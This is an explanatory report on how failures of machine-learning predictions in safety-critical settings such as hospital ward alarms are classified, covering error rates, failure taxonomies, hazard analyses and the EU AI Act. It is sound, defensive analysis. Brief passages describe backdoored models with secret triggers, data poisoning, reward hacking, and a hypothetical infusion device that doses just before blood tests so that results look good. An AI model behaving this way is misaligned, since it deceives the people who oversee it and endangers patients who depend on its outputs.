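# How failures of machine-learning predictions in safety-critical use are classified

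## What a failure is when a prediction informs a safety-critical decision

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of a programmer's rules. Developers take past cases with known answers, such as hospital records of what later happened to each patient, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to those answers. They then use the model on new cases. Hospitals use such models to warn staff of patients who are getting worse, carmakers to detect pedestrians, police forces to match faces, and welfare agencies to pick out claims for a fraud check. Here, a *prediction* is any output of a trained model that informs a decision, whether it is a label, a score, an alarm, a recommendation or a written answer, and whether or not it concerns the future. The *operator* is the person who sees the prediction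 and decides or acts, such as a nurse, a driver, a caseworker or a police officer.

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can cause death, injury or similarly serious harm. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists anti-lock brakes, ventilators and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors as examples, and defines harm mainly as injury, ill health and damage to property or the environment. A wrongful arrest or a benefit stopped in error would hardly qualify under that definition. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) treats an unwanted outcome as a harm, and so a matter of safety, once its severity for people passes some threshold. It discusses parole, medical treatment and loan approval alongside surgical robots and self-driving cars. This report uses "safety-critical" in that wider sense,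 which includes state decisions that can deprive people of their liberty or livelihood.

### From input data to outcome

On a hypothetical hospital ward, software collects each patient's latest pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results once a day. A model uses them to calculate a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the patient will deteriorate within a day, for example enough to need intensive care. If the score exceeds a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alarm appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse may then go to the bed or call a doctor, and the patient recovers or gets worse.

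Something can go wrong at every point on that path. The input may be wrong because a sensor slipped off a finger or someone typed a temperature into the wrong record. The model may rely on a pattern that held among its training patients but does not hold for this one. The score may be poorly calibrated, so that patient-days scored 20%, for example, do not end in deterioration about 20% of the time. A high threshold misses sick patients and a low one produces too many alarms, and no setting avoids both problems where the scores of stable and deteriorating patients overlap. The display may hide the alarm in a menu or show it after the crisis has begun. The nurse may be busy with another patient, doubt the alarm, or take the lack of one as proof that the patient is well. A correct decision may still not help if intensive care has no free bed. The recorded outcome can also mislead, because when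 a timely alarm leads to care that prevents deterioration, the alarm looks false in the records.

An error at one step can also cause errors at the next. In work on self-driving vehicles, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) separates primary errors, caused by a module's own poor performance, from propagated errors, caused by bad input from an earlier stage. For example, a poor camera image leads to a detection error, which leads the car to misjudge a location. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a harder case. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, yet no component seems to have failed when examined alone. This is why the textbook chapter *Safety* treats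 safety as a property of the whole system. A model cannot injure anyone by itself, and the chapter advises designers to regard every learned model as an unreliable component and build the rest of the system accordingly.

### Counting the errors of an alarm

The ward alarm gives one answer per patient per day, alarm or no alarm, and the patient then deteriorates or does not. An alarm for a patient who stays stable is a *false positive*. Silence before a deterioration is a *false negative*, or a miss. Four quantities describe how often each occurs:

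- *Sensitivity* is the share of real deteriorations for which the alarm sounds.
- *Specificity* is the share of uneventful patient-days on which it does not.
- The *base rate* is the share of all patient-days on which a deterioration really happens.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct.

Suppose the ward records 10,000 patient-days with 200 real deteriorations (a base rate of 2%), and the alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The deteriorations then produce 160 true alarms and 40 misses. The alarm also sounds on 10% of the 9,800 uneventful patient-days, which adds 980 false alarms.

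| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alarm | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of 1,140 alarms, 160 are correct: a positive predictive value of 14%, or about one in seven. The same result follows from the rates alone:

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

A full 25-bed ward would take 400 days to accumulate these numbers. Its nurses would see almost three alarms a day, with a correct one every two or three days. About every ten days, a patient would deteriorate without an alarm.

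The positive predictive value is only 14%, even though the model detects 80% of deteriorations and correctly classifies 90% of stable patient-days. Stable patient-days outnumber deteriorations by 49 to 1, so the 10% that trigger false alarms outnumber the deteriorations the model detects. In a unit where patients deteriorate on 10% of days, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 800 true alarms and 900 false ones per 10,000 patient-days, raising the positive predictive value to 47%. A hospital therefore cannot work out how likely an alarm is to be correct from sensitivity and specificity alone, the two figures vendors usually quote.

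The two errors also cause different harm, so safety analysts classify them separately. A miss delays treatment, while a false alarm takes up time and attention. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines a camera-based system that must recognise a sign and raise a proximity alert. Its fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the events that could produce it, has one entry for a sign the system falsely confirms and another for a sign it fails to confirm. The analysis attributes both to insufficient model performance and lists random hardware breakdowns separately.

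### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms for such chains of events. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error.

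Suppose a programmer forgot that a few thermometers on the ward report in Fahrenheit. This fault stays dormant until a Fahrenheit reading arrives. The software then stores an impossible temperature, which is an error. The score jumps and the nurse gets an alarm for a healthy patient, which is a failure. If the patient's other readings would have set off the alarm anyway, the error never shows on the screen and no failure occurs. Avižienis and colleagues describe a failure of one system as an external fault for any other system that depends on its service, and they count people among the systems. The false alarm is therefore a failure of the software and a fault for the ward, where it may pull a nurse away from someone who needs her.

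The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" do not have fixed meanings across engineering. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international software vocabulary that reverses the order of the first two. In that vocabulary, an error, which may be a human mistake, appears as a fault in the software, and the fault can then produce a failure. The 2004 order, in which a fault leads to an error, is still in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by calling software tools. A malformed call from which the agent recovers is only an error, but an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure even if the final answer is good.

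### Failure without a defect

A learned model fits this chain awkwardly, because the chain assumes that someone can say what correct service is. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) explains that a specification for ordinary software determines whether the output for any given input is right, so a single wrong result for a valid input reveals a problem. Plenty of ordinary software has no written specification, but the paper argues that the software's developers could in principle supply one on demand and use it to decide which component is to blame.

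A ward alarm that predicts which patients will need intensive care can be wrong even if its code has no bug. Two patients may have identical readings on Monday, and on Tuesday one is in intensive care and the other goes home. A program that uses only those readings must give both patients the same prediction, so it will be wrong about one of them however its code is corrected. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) warns that an incorrect classification does not necessarily point to a bug, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug. The second paper still holds developers responsible, because they choose the data and the type of model and can choose badly, for example by assuming that a person's physical features can identify a criminal.

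Safety engineers have tried to repair the chain in different ways. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) extends the term "fault" to cover flawed algorithms, poor model design and poor data. This helps when the training records were wrong, but not with the two identical patients. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, changes the links. Limits in the training data or the model's design leave the model with an *insufficiency*. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose it and produce an erroneous output. A safety-related failure occurs if later checks do not compensate and the system can then act unsafely. Road-vehicle standards also distinguish faults from insufficiencies. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 deals with hardware faults and systematic faults, ISO 21448 adds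 functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems in conjunction with the other two.

In place of a complete specification, Burton puts a bargain. Engineers state assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs, and accept the system if

P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

where AC is the lowest probability that they are willing to tolerate. The choice of guarantee matters a great deal. If the ward's guarantee were simply "the alarm agrees with the outcome", the alarm would break it on 1,020 of 10,000 patient-days, a failure rate of 10.2%. A disconnected alarm that never sounds would break it on only 200, or 2%, and would pass the stricter test. Each safety goal therefore needs its own guarantees, and Burton allows for bounds on false positives and false negatives, on successive errors, and on how evenly errors fall across types of input. He also concedes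 that any measured rate is an approximation, since nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input will turn up in use.

Machine learning and safety engineering have very different standards for acceptable error. The National Academies contrast a 5% error rate, considered excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards can demand of critical subsystems. Image classifiers may well improve on 5%, but even one error in a thousand would be a million times that limit.

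### Mode, cause and effect

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a *failure mode* as the manner in which failure occurs. For a valve, the mode might be "does not open". This is separate from why the valve stuck (the cause) and what then happened to the boiler (the effect). For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, "no alarm before a deterioration" is a mode. A loose sensor, a high threshold or a lack of similar patients in the training data could cause it. The patient may die, or there may be no effect if a nurse notices the deterioration in time. The vocabulary also includes human failure modes, in which a function is lost because of something a person did or did not do.

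Failure mode and effects analysis builds on this distinction. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) made a version of it a military standard. Researchers disagree about whether the method suits learned models. Khlaaf thinks it does not, because it examines parts one at a time and was developed around random hardware breakdowns with measurable rates, whereas software fails systematically, because of its design. Pan and colleagues keep the method and extend it to interfaces between components and to human conditions such as unclear lines of escalation. Khlaaf's objection counts against any analysis that stops at the model, but not against separating mode, cause and effect. An investigator who does not separate them may replace a sensor when the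 threshold was at fault.

### Four kinds of failed prediction and three responses

Published classifications sort failures by component, cause and harm, among other things. The scheme below draws on several literatures, and no single source appears to set out exactly these classes and responses.

A *wrong prediction* is a single output that does not match the truth or is unsafe to act on. Predictions are *skewed* when they shift as a whole, because the data or conditions in use differ from those in training or because the system's own decisions alter its data. They are *biased* when their errors or burdens fall systematically more on some groups of people than others. An *adversarially corrupted prediction* is one that someone changed by deliberately altering the input, the training data or the model.

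These classes overlap, and by the strict standard of the previous paragraphs they mix modes with causes. The prediction for one of the 40 missed patients may belong to all four. The alarm was wrong about her. If the hospital has switched to new blood-pressure monitors and scores have dropped across the ward, the predictions are also skewed. If the alarm misses women more often than men, they are biased, and if an intruder edited her record, her prediction was corrupted. The classes are kept apart because each requires different evidence. An investigator can tell from her chart alone that the alarm was wrong, but has to compare present data with the training data to find skew, and compare groups to find bias. Corruption can be detected only from traces of tampering.

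An operator's *reliance* on a prediction is observable behavior, whereas *trust* is an attitude. (The 2004 taxonomy defines trust as accepted dependence, which is closer to reliance.) *Overtrust* means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, as when a nurse skips a bedside check because no alarm has sounded. *Distrust* means considering a prediction and rejecting it because the system seems unreliable, which is a failure when the prediction was right. *Ignoring* means not attending to the output at all. A nurse who has muted the screen misses the 160 true alarms along with the 980 false ones, whereas one who considers and dismisses each alarm may still be persuaded by the next.

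## What the published classifications sort by

Most published classifications sort failed predictions by one property, such as who caused the failure, when a technology is likely to encounter it, where in the system it began, or what pattern the errors form. That property is usually chosen to suit the intended readers, and it determines which failures the classification names.

### Who caused it

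*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, sorts failures by intent, because a security team that finds a bad prediction wants to know whether somebody caused it. The paper classifies a failure as intentional when an attacker is trying to subvert the system, and as unintentional when the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". It lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones.

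Seven of the eleven attacks can change an output. Attackers can alter the input (a perturbation attack), contaminate the training data (poisoning), or put a misleading object in front of a camera, such as printed eyewear that defeats face recognition. They can craft a query that makes the system perform a different task, tamper with a model that other developers will download, or exploit an ordinary flaw in software the model depends on. A malicious supplier can deliver a backdoored model that behaves normally until a secret trigger appears. The other four attacks take information without changing the predictions. The attacker recovers private features, finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, copies the model by querying it or, as the model's supplier, recovers a customer's training data.

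Two of the unintentional failures concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. In *reward hacking*, the system pursues a stated reward that differs from what the designers wanted. *Side effects* are damage the system does to its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The other four are *distributional shift* (the environment in use differs from the one in testing), *natural adversarial examples* (unaltered inputs that happen to cause the model to fail), *common corruptions* such as tilted or noisy images, and *incomplete testing* under realistic conditions.

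Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers. In their judgement, seven of the eleven attacks break no technical access rule, because the attacker only does what a legitimate user could do. A law against unauthorised access might therefore not cover them. Intent is harder for an investigator to use, because it can't be determined from the system's output. One of their examples of unrealistic testing is a stop sign that the wind has knocked down. If a vandal had removed the sign to confuse cars, the camera image would be the same, but the failure would be classified as intentional.

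Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates security failures, which are losses of confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. Its example of a safety failure is a system that serves some users worse than others without being told to. It also marks each failure mode as novel if it occurs only in agents, or existing if it also occurs in other AI systems, as bias and invented content do. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories in June 2026, after a year of test attacks on deployed agents.

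### When and where it arises

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, wrote for people who oversee safety in hospitals, and they sort by when medicine is likely to meet each problem. They expected classifiers that support diagnosis to come first, then systems that recommend treatment, and much later autonomous systems that go on learning in use. Their eleven issues follow that order:

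- *Short term:* distributional shift; insensitivity to impact, where the model ignores that a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm; black-box decisions that nobody can inspect; and an "unsafe failure mode", where the system predicts despite having no confidence or too little information.
- *Medium term:* automation complacency, where clinicians give a prediction more weight than it deserves; reinforcement of outmoded practice, as when a system trained on old records cannot adapt to the withdrawal of a drug; and self-fulfilling predictions.
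- *Long term:* negative side effects, reward hacking, unsafe exploration of new strategies, and oversight that takes more time than anyone can give.

Challen and colleagues take the long-term issues from a general framework for AI safety and illustrate them with hypothetical devices. For example, an automated heparin infusion might learn to give a pulse of the drug just before each blood test, so that the results look good even though the patient's clotting is poorly controlled between tests.

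Sorting failures by when they are expected helps a hospital decide what to worry about now, but the timing is a forecast and goes out of date. It also separates problems that occur together. Challen and colleagues place complacency in the medium term, yet they say it can arise with any kind of decision support, which would include the rule-based systems hospitals had long used. Their framework leaves out attackers. Although the paper's title mentions bias, the framework treats it only as a flaw in the training sample that leads to distributional shift, and they set aside unequal access to care as beyond their remit.

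*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by where they originate. It divides them into input, inference, output and non-technical risks, and subdivides these into dimensions such as accuracy, fairness and robustness. The atlas comes from IBM, whose customers use it to decide which risks apply to a planned system. No single scheme has displaced the rest, and many organisations have already classified their systems using other definitions, so the team also built software that maps the atlas's entries onto those of other catalogues.

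These schemes cover little about the person who receives the prediction, apart from the entry on complacency. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, start with that person and divide the work people do with AI into four stages. People first allocate tasks between themselves and the system, then interact with it, then learn from feedback how far to rely on it, and finally adopt it as a routine part of the organisation. Ahmed, Anni and Rony identify six clusters of risk across these stages: trust miscalibration, cognitive burden, accountability gaps, capability erosion (the loss of skills that people no longer practise), goal misalignment, and anxiety or stress about AI.

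The trust cluster covers both approving recommendations without checking them and rejecting an accurate system after one visible mistake. Alert fatigue, in which people stop noticing warnings because there are so many, belongs to the cognitive burden cluster. This supports treating ignored warnings separately from distrust, since an overloaded nurse may have no opinion about the alarm's reliability. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how problems in one cluster can contribute to problems in another, for example when overload leads people to accept recommendations uncritically. They drew these links from literature in several fields and say that their strength and direction remain largely untested, so their diagram is a set of hypotheses.

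### What pattern the errors form

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, replace categories with questions. "Left shifting" is engineers' jargon for moving work to an earlier point in a project. For any place where a system gives information to a person, the analyst asks six things about the output:

- *Accuracy:* for an input drawn from a given distribution, how probable is an acceptable response?
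- *Bias:* do the unacceptable responses have a persistent structure?
- *Variability:* how constant is the response when the same input comes again?
- *Stability:* how much does the output change after a small change in the input?
- *Uncertainty:* how does the system handle inputs of differing confidence, and how does it report its confidence in the output?
- *Robustness:* does performance decline gracefully for inputs near the edge of the design conditions, or slightly outside them?

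Larwood and colleagues prefer "acceptable" to "correct" because some systems, such as image generators, have no single correct output. Variability is easy to confuse with instability. A language model that gives two different answers to the same question is variable. A display that turns green above 50% and red below it always shows the same color for the same reading, so it is not variable. It is unstable, though, because it flickers when a reading wavers around 50%. Their definition of bias is much wider than the one used for the four kinds of failed prediction. An alarm that fails mostly at night would count as biased, even if no group of patients suffered more than another.

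The analyst then compares how the person means to use the output with what its designer intended, and classifies the person's intention as use, misuse, abuse or disuse. Research on how people work with automation has long used these terms.

The hospital ward from the previous section does not appear in any of these works, so the placements below are interpretations based on their definitions. A dash means that the scheme has no obvious entry.

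| Event on the ward | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Challen and colleagues | Larwood and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm for a patient whose readings match those of a stable one | – | Unsafe failure mode, if the readings held too little information | Accuracy | – |
| New monitors shift the scores of the whole ward | Distributional shift | Distributional shift | Accuracy or robustness | – |
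| The alarm misses women more often than men | – | Distributional shift, if the training sample caused it | Bias | Goal misalignment |
| An intruder edits a patient's record | Perturbation attack | – | Stability, if the edit was small | – |
| A nurse skips a check because no alarm sounded | – | Automation complacency | Misuse | Trust miscalibration |
| A nurse stops looking after too many false alarms | – | – | Disuse | Cognitive burden |

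Only Larwood and colleagues' questions cover all six events, partly because the questions can overlap and partly because "accuracy" is broad enough to include almost any failure. An analyst who records only that accuracy was low has learned little about what to repair.

### How engineers list failures in advance

A taxonomy names failures in general. To find out how a particular alarm could fail, preferably before it reaches a ward, its designers use failure mode and effects analysis, which lists each failure mode in its own row of a table. For the alarm's screen, one mode might be "alarm appears too late". A possible cause is that laboratory results arrive after the daily calculation, and the effect is that the patient deteriorates before anyone comes. The designers rank the rows, typically by severity and likelihood, and change the design to address the worst-ranked modes.

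Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that this road-vehicle safety standard requires failure analyses, but they doubt that machine learning adds any new failure modes. A learned model can have unusual faults in its training set or learning algorithm, which justify special tools for finding them. But these faults can only raise the model's error rate. The model therefore has one failure mode, an incorrect output for some input, which it shares with most other software.

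Taken literally, this would leave the alarm's model with a single row, "incorrect output", which covers both a missed deterioration and a false alarm and doesn't help an engineer imagine how either might happen. Chemical engineers had a similar problem with pipes, because flow can go wrong in several ways. In the 1970s they developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of experts agrees on the scope and divides the plant into elements called nodes. It then combines a fixed set of *guide words*, such as "no", "more", "less" and "early", with the attributes of each node. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", and the team asks what would cause that deviation, what harm would follow and what would prevent it. The guide words lead the team to consider deviations that nobody would have thought of unprompted.

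Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted the method to systems that contain learned models. Their case is an underwater vehicle that must find a dock with the help of a camera and an object-detection network. They apply the guide words at three levels:

1. At the system level, the nodes include the data link from camera to classifier. The deviation "no action" leads to an erratic trajectory, because the current pushes the vehicle about. One cause is missing sensor data, and one remedy is acoustic guidance as a second way to find the dock.
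2. At the level of the model's development, the nodes include data collection and labelling. "Wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy, and a check of labels against the truth can catch it. Qi and colleagues call this a *latent hazard*, since a wrong label can cause an accident only through the vehicle that later uses the model.
3. Inside the model, the nodes are layers or blocks of layers. "Imprecise extracting" of image features leads to wrong outputs, and too few layers may be the cause.

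Some of the old guide words needed new meanings. "Less", which had meant too little water or additive, now means a smaller amount of data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed". "Perturbed" extends the analysis to attacks, so "perturbed dataset" means data poisoning.

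The method depends heavily on the people who use it. Qi and colleagues connect the levels partly through shared guide words, so that "no localisation" at one level prompts the team to look for a link with "no action" at another. They concede that experts may choose different words for the same cause, in which case the link is lost. They also sketch a way to calculate how causes and remedies at different levels affect one another, but they use illustrative probabilities. Their single case study shows that a team can carry out the analysis, but not how many real failures it would have caught.

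Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, works backwards from harm. Engineers list the losses that matter to each affected party and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map the controls meant to prevent those conditions, which can be software, people or rules. For each control, they ask what happens if it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. Finally, they look for possible causes of these faults. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that developers of machine-learning products seldom use this method or failure mode and effects analysis, which take time and expertise that most teams lack.

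Hong and colleagues used a language model to do much of the work of listing losses and hazards for an application that recommends hiking trails. For 20 affected parties, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The hazard step cost less than two dollars. One hazard they had not expected was that the system might send people into ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions. The position paper offers only this example and does not compare the list with harms that later occurred. The example shows that a language model can generate hazards at little cost, but developers still have to judge which ones matter.

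### An air-traffic example, step by step

Larwood and colleagues use their questions much like guide words, and demonstrate the procedure on an imaginary air-traffic system inspired by a real event. In December 2023 an aircraft declared a fuel emergency, and it missed an opportunity to land earlier because the controller, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, "was faced with a complex and high workload scenario". In the imaginary version, an AI system recommends changes to an airport's runway schedule, and an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing.

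1. The analysts draw the activities of controller and system side by side. Each runs through its own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. Both assess the situation and work out where to insert the extra aircraft in the landing sequence.
2. They mark every point at which information passes between the two. At one of these the system recommends a new sequence and the controller observes it.
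3. They attach general failure modes to that point. The output may be unstable, or the controller may be unable to understand it in time.
4. They restate these in terms of the job. The recommended sequence keeps changing, the recommendation makes no sense to the controller, or it makes sense only after too much thought.
5. They trace each failure forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes.

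When a recommendation makes no sense, the controller has to choose between it and a plan of their own, and time spent puzzling over it cancels the benefit of having it. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop trying to understand the system and ignore it, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse. The controller may also accept the recommendation without understanding it, which they call misuse. They identify two possible causes of such a recommendation. The situation may lie at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, which is a robustness error, or small changes in the input may keep reordering the sequence, which is a stability error.

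The remedies depend on the type of failure. Designers can improve robustness by adding a safety margin to the range of conditions the system is designed for, or by having the system warn when it nears the edge of that range, though the edge is hard to detect. They can reduce instability by adding hysteresis, which keeps the current output until the input has moved clearly past the threshold. Without it, fluctuations can get worse when one unstable component feeds another. The airport can address misuse and disuse by training its controllers and watching for unusual patterns in how often they accept recommendations.

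In this example, one machine failure leads to two opposite human failures, so the airport cannot predict what its controllers will do from a list of machine failures and has to classify their responses separately. None of the six questions covers whether a person can understand the output in time, although the analysis of the example depends on it. Larwood and colleagues say that their questions are not exhaustive, and they invite additions. Because the system is fictional, the example does not show how often controllers would ignore such recommendations or accept them blindly.

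### What the EU AI Act separates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts the same problems by the duties it applies to "high-risk" systems, including certain systems for policing and for decisions about public benefits.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their data sets for biases that are likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate, which guards against skewed predictions as well as biased ones. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers attacks on training data, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, and *feedback loops*, in which a system that keeps learning takes in the effects of its own biased outputs.

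Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on outputs too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act has no term for the opposite errors of rejecting a correct output, as when a nurse mutes a useful alarm, or failing to notice one.

"Bias" has at least two meanings in these articles: a property of data and outputs in Articles 10 and 15, and a human tendency in Article 14. The Act also classes feedback loops as bias, whereas the four-part scheme classes them as skew. In July 2026, the month before most of these duties were due to apply, the EU postponed them.

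### The objection that the classes overlap

In the four-part scheme, "wrong" describes a single case, "skewed" a pattern over all cases, "biased" a pattern across groups, and "corrupted" a cause. Because the classes sort by different things, the missed patient in the previous section could belong to all four. A hospital that files every incident under one label would have to choose arbitrarily. If it allows several labels, its counts will add up to more than the number of incidents.

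A single failure can still fall into several categories when a classification sorts by one property. Challen and colleagues describe a system that is given an unfamiliar kind of case and reports a low risk of cancer, without signalling any doubt, to a busy clinician, who then stops considering alternatives. This event involves two of their short-term issues and one medium-term issue.

Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, come closest to the four-part scheme, although they have no class for errors that fall on particular groups. They begin with the *generalization error* of a model h, the probability that its output differs from the true answer y for an input x:

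R(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y)

A model has some probability of making a wrong prediction when the pairs of x and y come from the same distribution as the training data. *Distributional error* is the increase in this probability when the cases in use come from a different distribution. *Adversarial error* is misprediction caused by deliberate changes to the input. Under these definitions, a single prediction cannot be a distributional error, because the term describes a difference between two rates. But every case that contributes to the increase is a wrong prediction, so the definitions overlap.

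Mohseni and colleagues keep the three errors apart because researchers measure them differently. They estimate generalization error on held-out cases of the same kind as the training data. For distributional error they need cases that differ from the training data, such as photographs with added corruptions, and for adversarial error they need strong and varied attacks. A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another. This is the main reply to the objection, and the ward's figures can illustrate it. The alarm missed 40 of 200 deteriorations. Suppose that half of the 200 patients were women, and that the hospital changed its blood-pressure monitors halfway through the period:

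| Missed deteriorations | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new monitors | 2 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 5 of 100 |
| After the new monitors | 28 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 35 of 100 |
| Total | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |

The alarm's overall sensitivity is 80%. Sensitivity fell from 95% to 65% between the earlier and later dates, which points to skew. It is 70% for women and 90% for men, which points to bias. The three results come from mostly the same patients, but none makes the others redundant. Only the full table shows that the gap between women and men opened after the monitors changed, when the alarm began to miss more than half of the women's deteriorations. Each of the 40 missed deteriorations is an incorrect output in Salay and colleagues' terms, but the hospital could not trace the misses to the monitors from that description alone.

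The reply's other claim, that each class needs its own remedy, is weaker. In this example, one repair, such as converting the new monitors' readings to the old scale, might remove both the skew and the bias. The techniques that Mohseni and colleagues review also do not divide neatly by type of error. More varied training data, for instance, may help with ordinary errors as well as shifted conditions. Mohseni and colleagues instead group the techniques by safety strategy: designing a model that engineers can verify, improving its performance and robustness, and detecting errors while it runs.

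Corruption is the class that most needs a separate remedy. If an intruder had edited the record of one of the 28 women, the table would not show it, and the hospital would have to check its access logs. It would then need to restore the record and close the route the intruder used. Retraining the model on recent records, a natural response to skew, could make the damage worse because the model would learn from the altered data.

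## Wrong predictions

A disconnected ward alarm has a higher accuracy, or share of correct answers, than the working one (98% versus about 90%), because accuracy counts every error as equally bad. To compare the two alarms sensibly, the hospital has to specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

Suppose the hospital counts a false alarm as one unit of harm and a miss as 19. The working alarm, with 980 false alarms and 40 misses, then causes 980 + 40 × 19 = 1,740 units of harm. The disconnected alarm, with 200 misses, causes 200 × 19 = 3,800. The working alarm prevents 160 misses but raises 980 false alarms, so it is worth having if a miss is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm.

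The same weights determine the best threshold. Let p be the probability that a patient with certain readings will deteriorate, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and let correct answers cost nothing. If the alarm sounds, it is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. Sounding is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

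which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If missing a deteriorating patient is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarm should sound once the probability of deterioration exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Of 20 patients at exactly that probability, 19 would stay stable, and disturbing them would do as much harm as missing the one who deteriorates. A low positive predictive value therefore does not prove that the threshold is wrong.

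Developers who train a model only for accuracy in effect treat false positives and false negatives as equally serious. Challen and colleagues describe a comparison in which dermatologists and an image classifier both had trouble telling benign from malignant pigmented lesions. The dermatologists erred towards calling lesions malignant, which made them look less accurate. Challen and colleagues consider this caution essential to safety and want developers to take the seriousness of each kind of error into account when training models.

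The formula simplifies by treating every false alarm as equally harmful, though the tenth of a shift may do more harm than the first if nurses have begun to ignore them. It also works only if p is a real probability, and many models produce scores that are not actual probabilities, even if they look like them.

### Confident errors

A threshold of 5% works as intended only if about 5% of the patients who score 5% deteriorate. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this ideal. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin b a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

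ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in b − observed frequency in b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in the bin and N the total. The scores below are invented to fit the ward's totals.

| Score | Patient-days | Average score | Deteriorations | Observed frequency | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 8,860 | 1% | 40 | 0.45% | 0.55 |
| 5% to 50% | 1,000 | 12% | 90 | 9% | 3 |
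| Over 50% | 140 | 80% | 70 | 50% | 30 |

The ECE is 0.886 × 0.55 + 0.100 × 3 + 0.014 × 30, or about 1.2 percentage points. It is this low even though half the patients in the bottom row stayed stable after the model gave them an average risk of 80%. These confident errors have little effect on the ECE because the row holds only 1.4% of patient-days. Finding them requires checking each bin separately.

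Calibration also does not guarantee that a model is useful. A program that gave every patient a score of 2%, the ward's base rate, would have an ECE of zero but could not tell any two patients apart. The usual measure of that ability is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would make it poorly calibrated but would not change its AUROC.

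### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals began using it.

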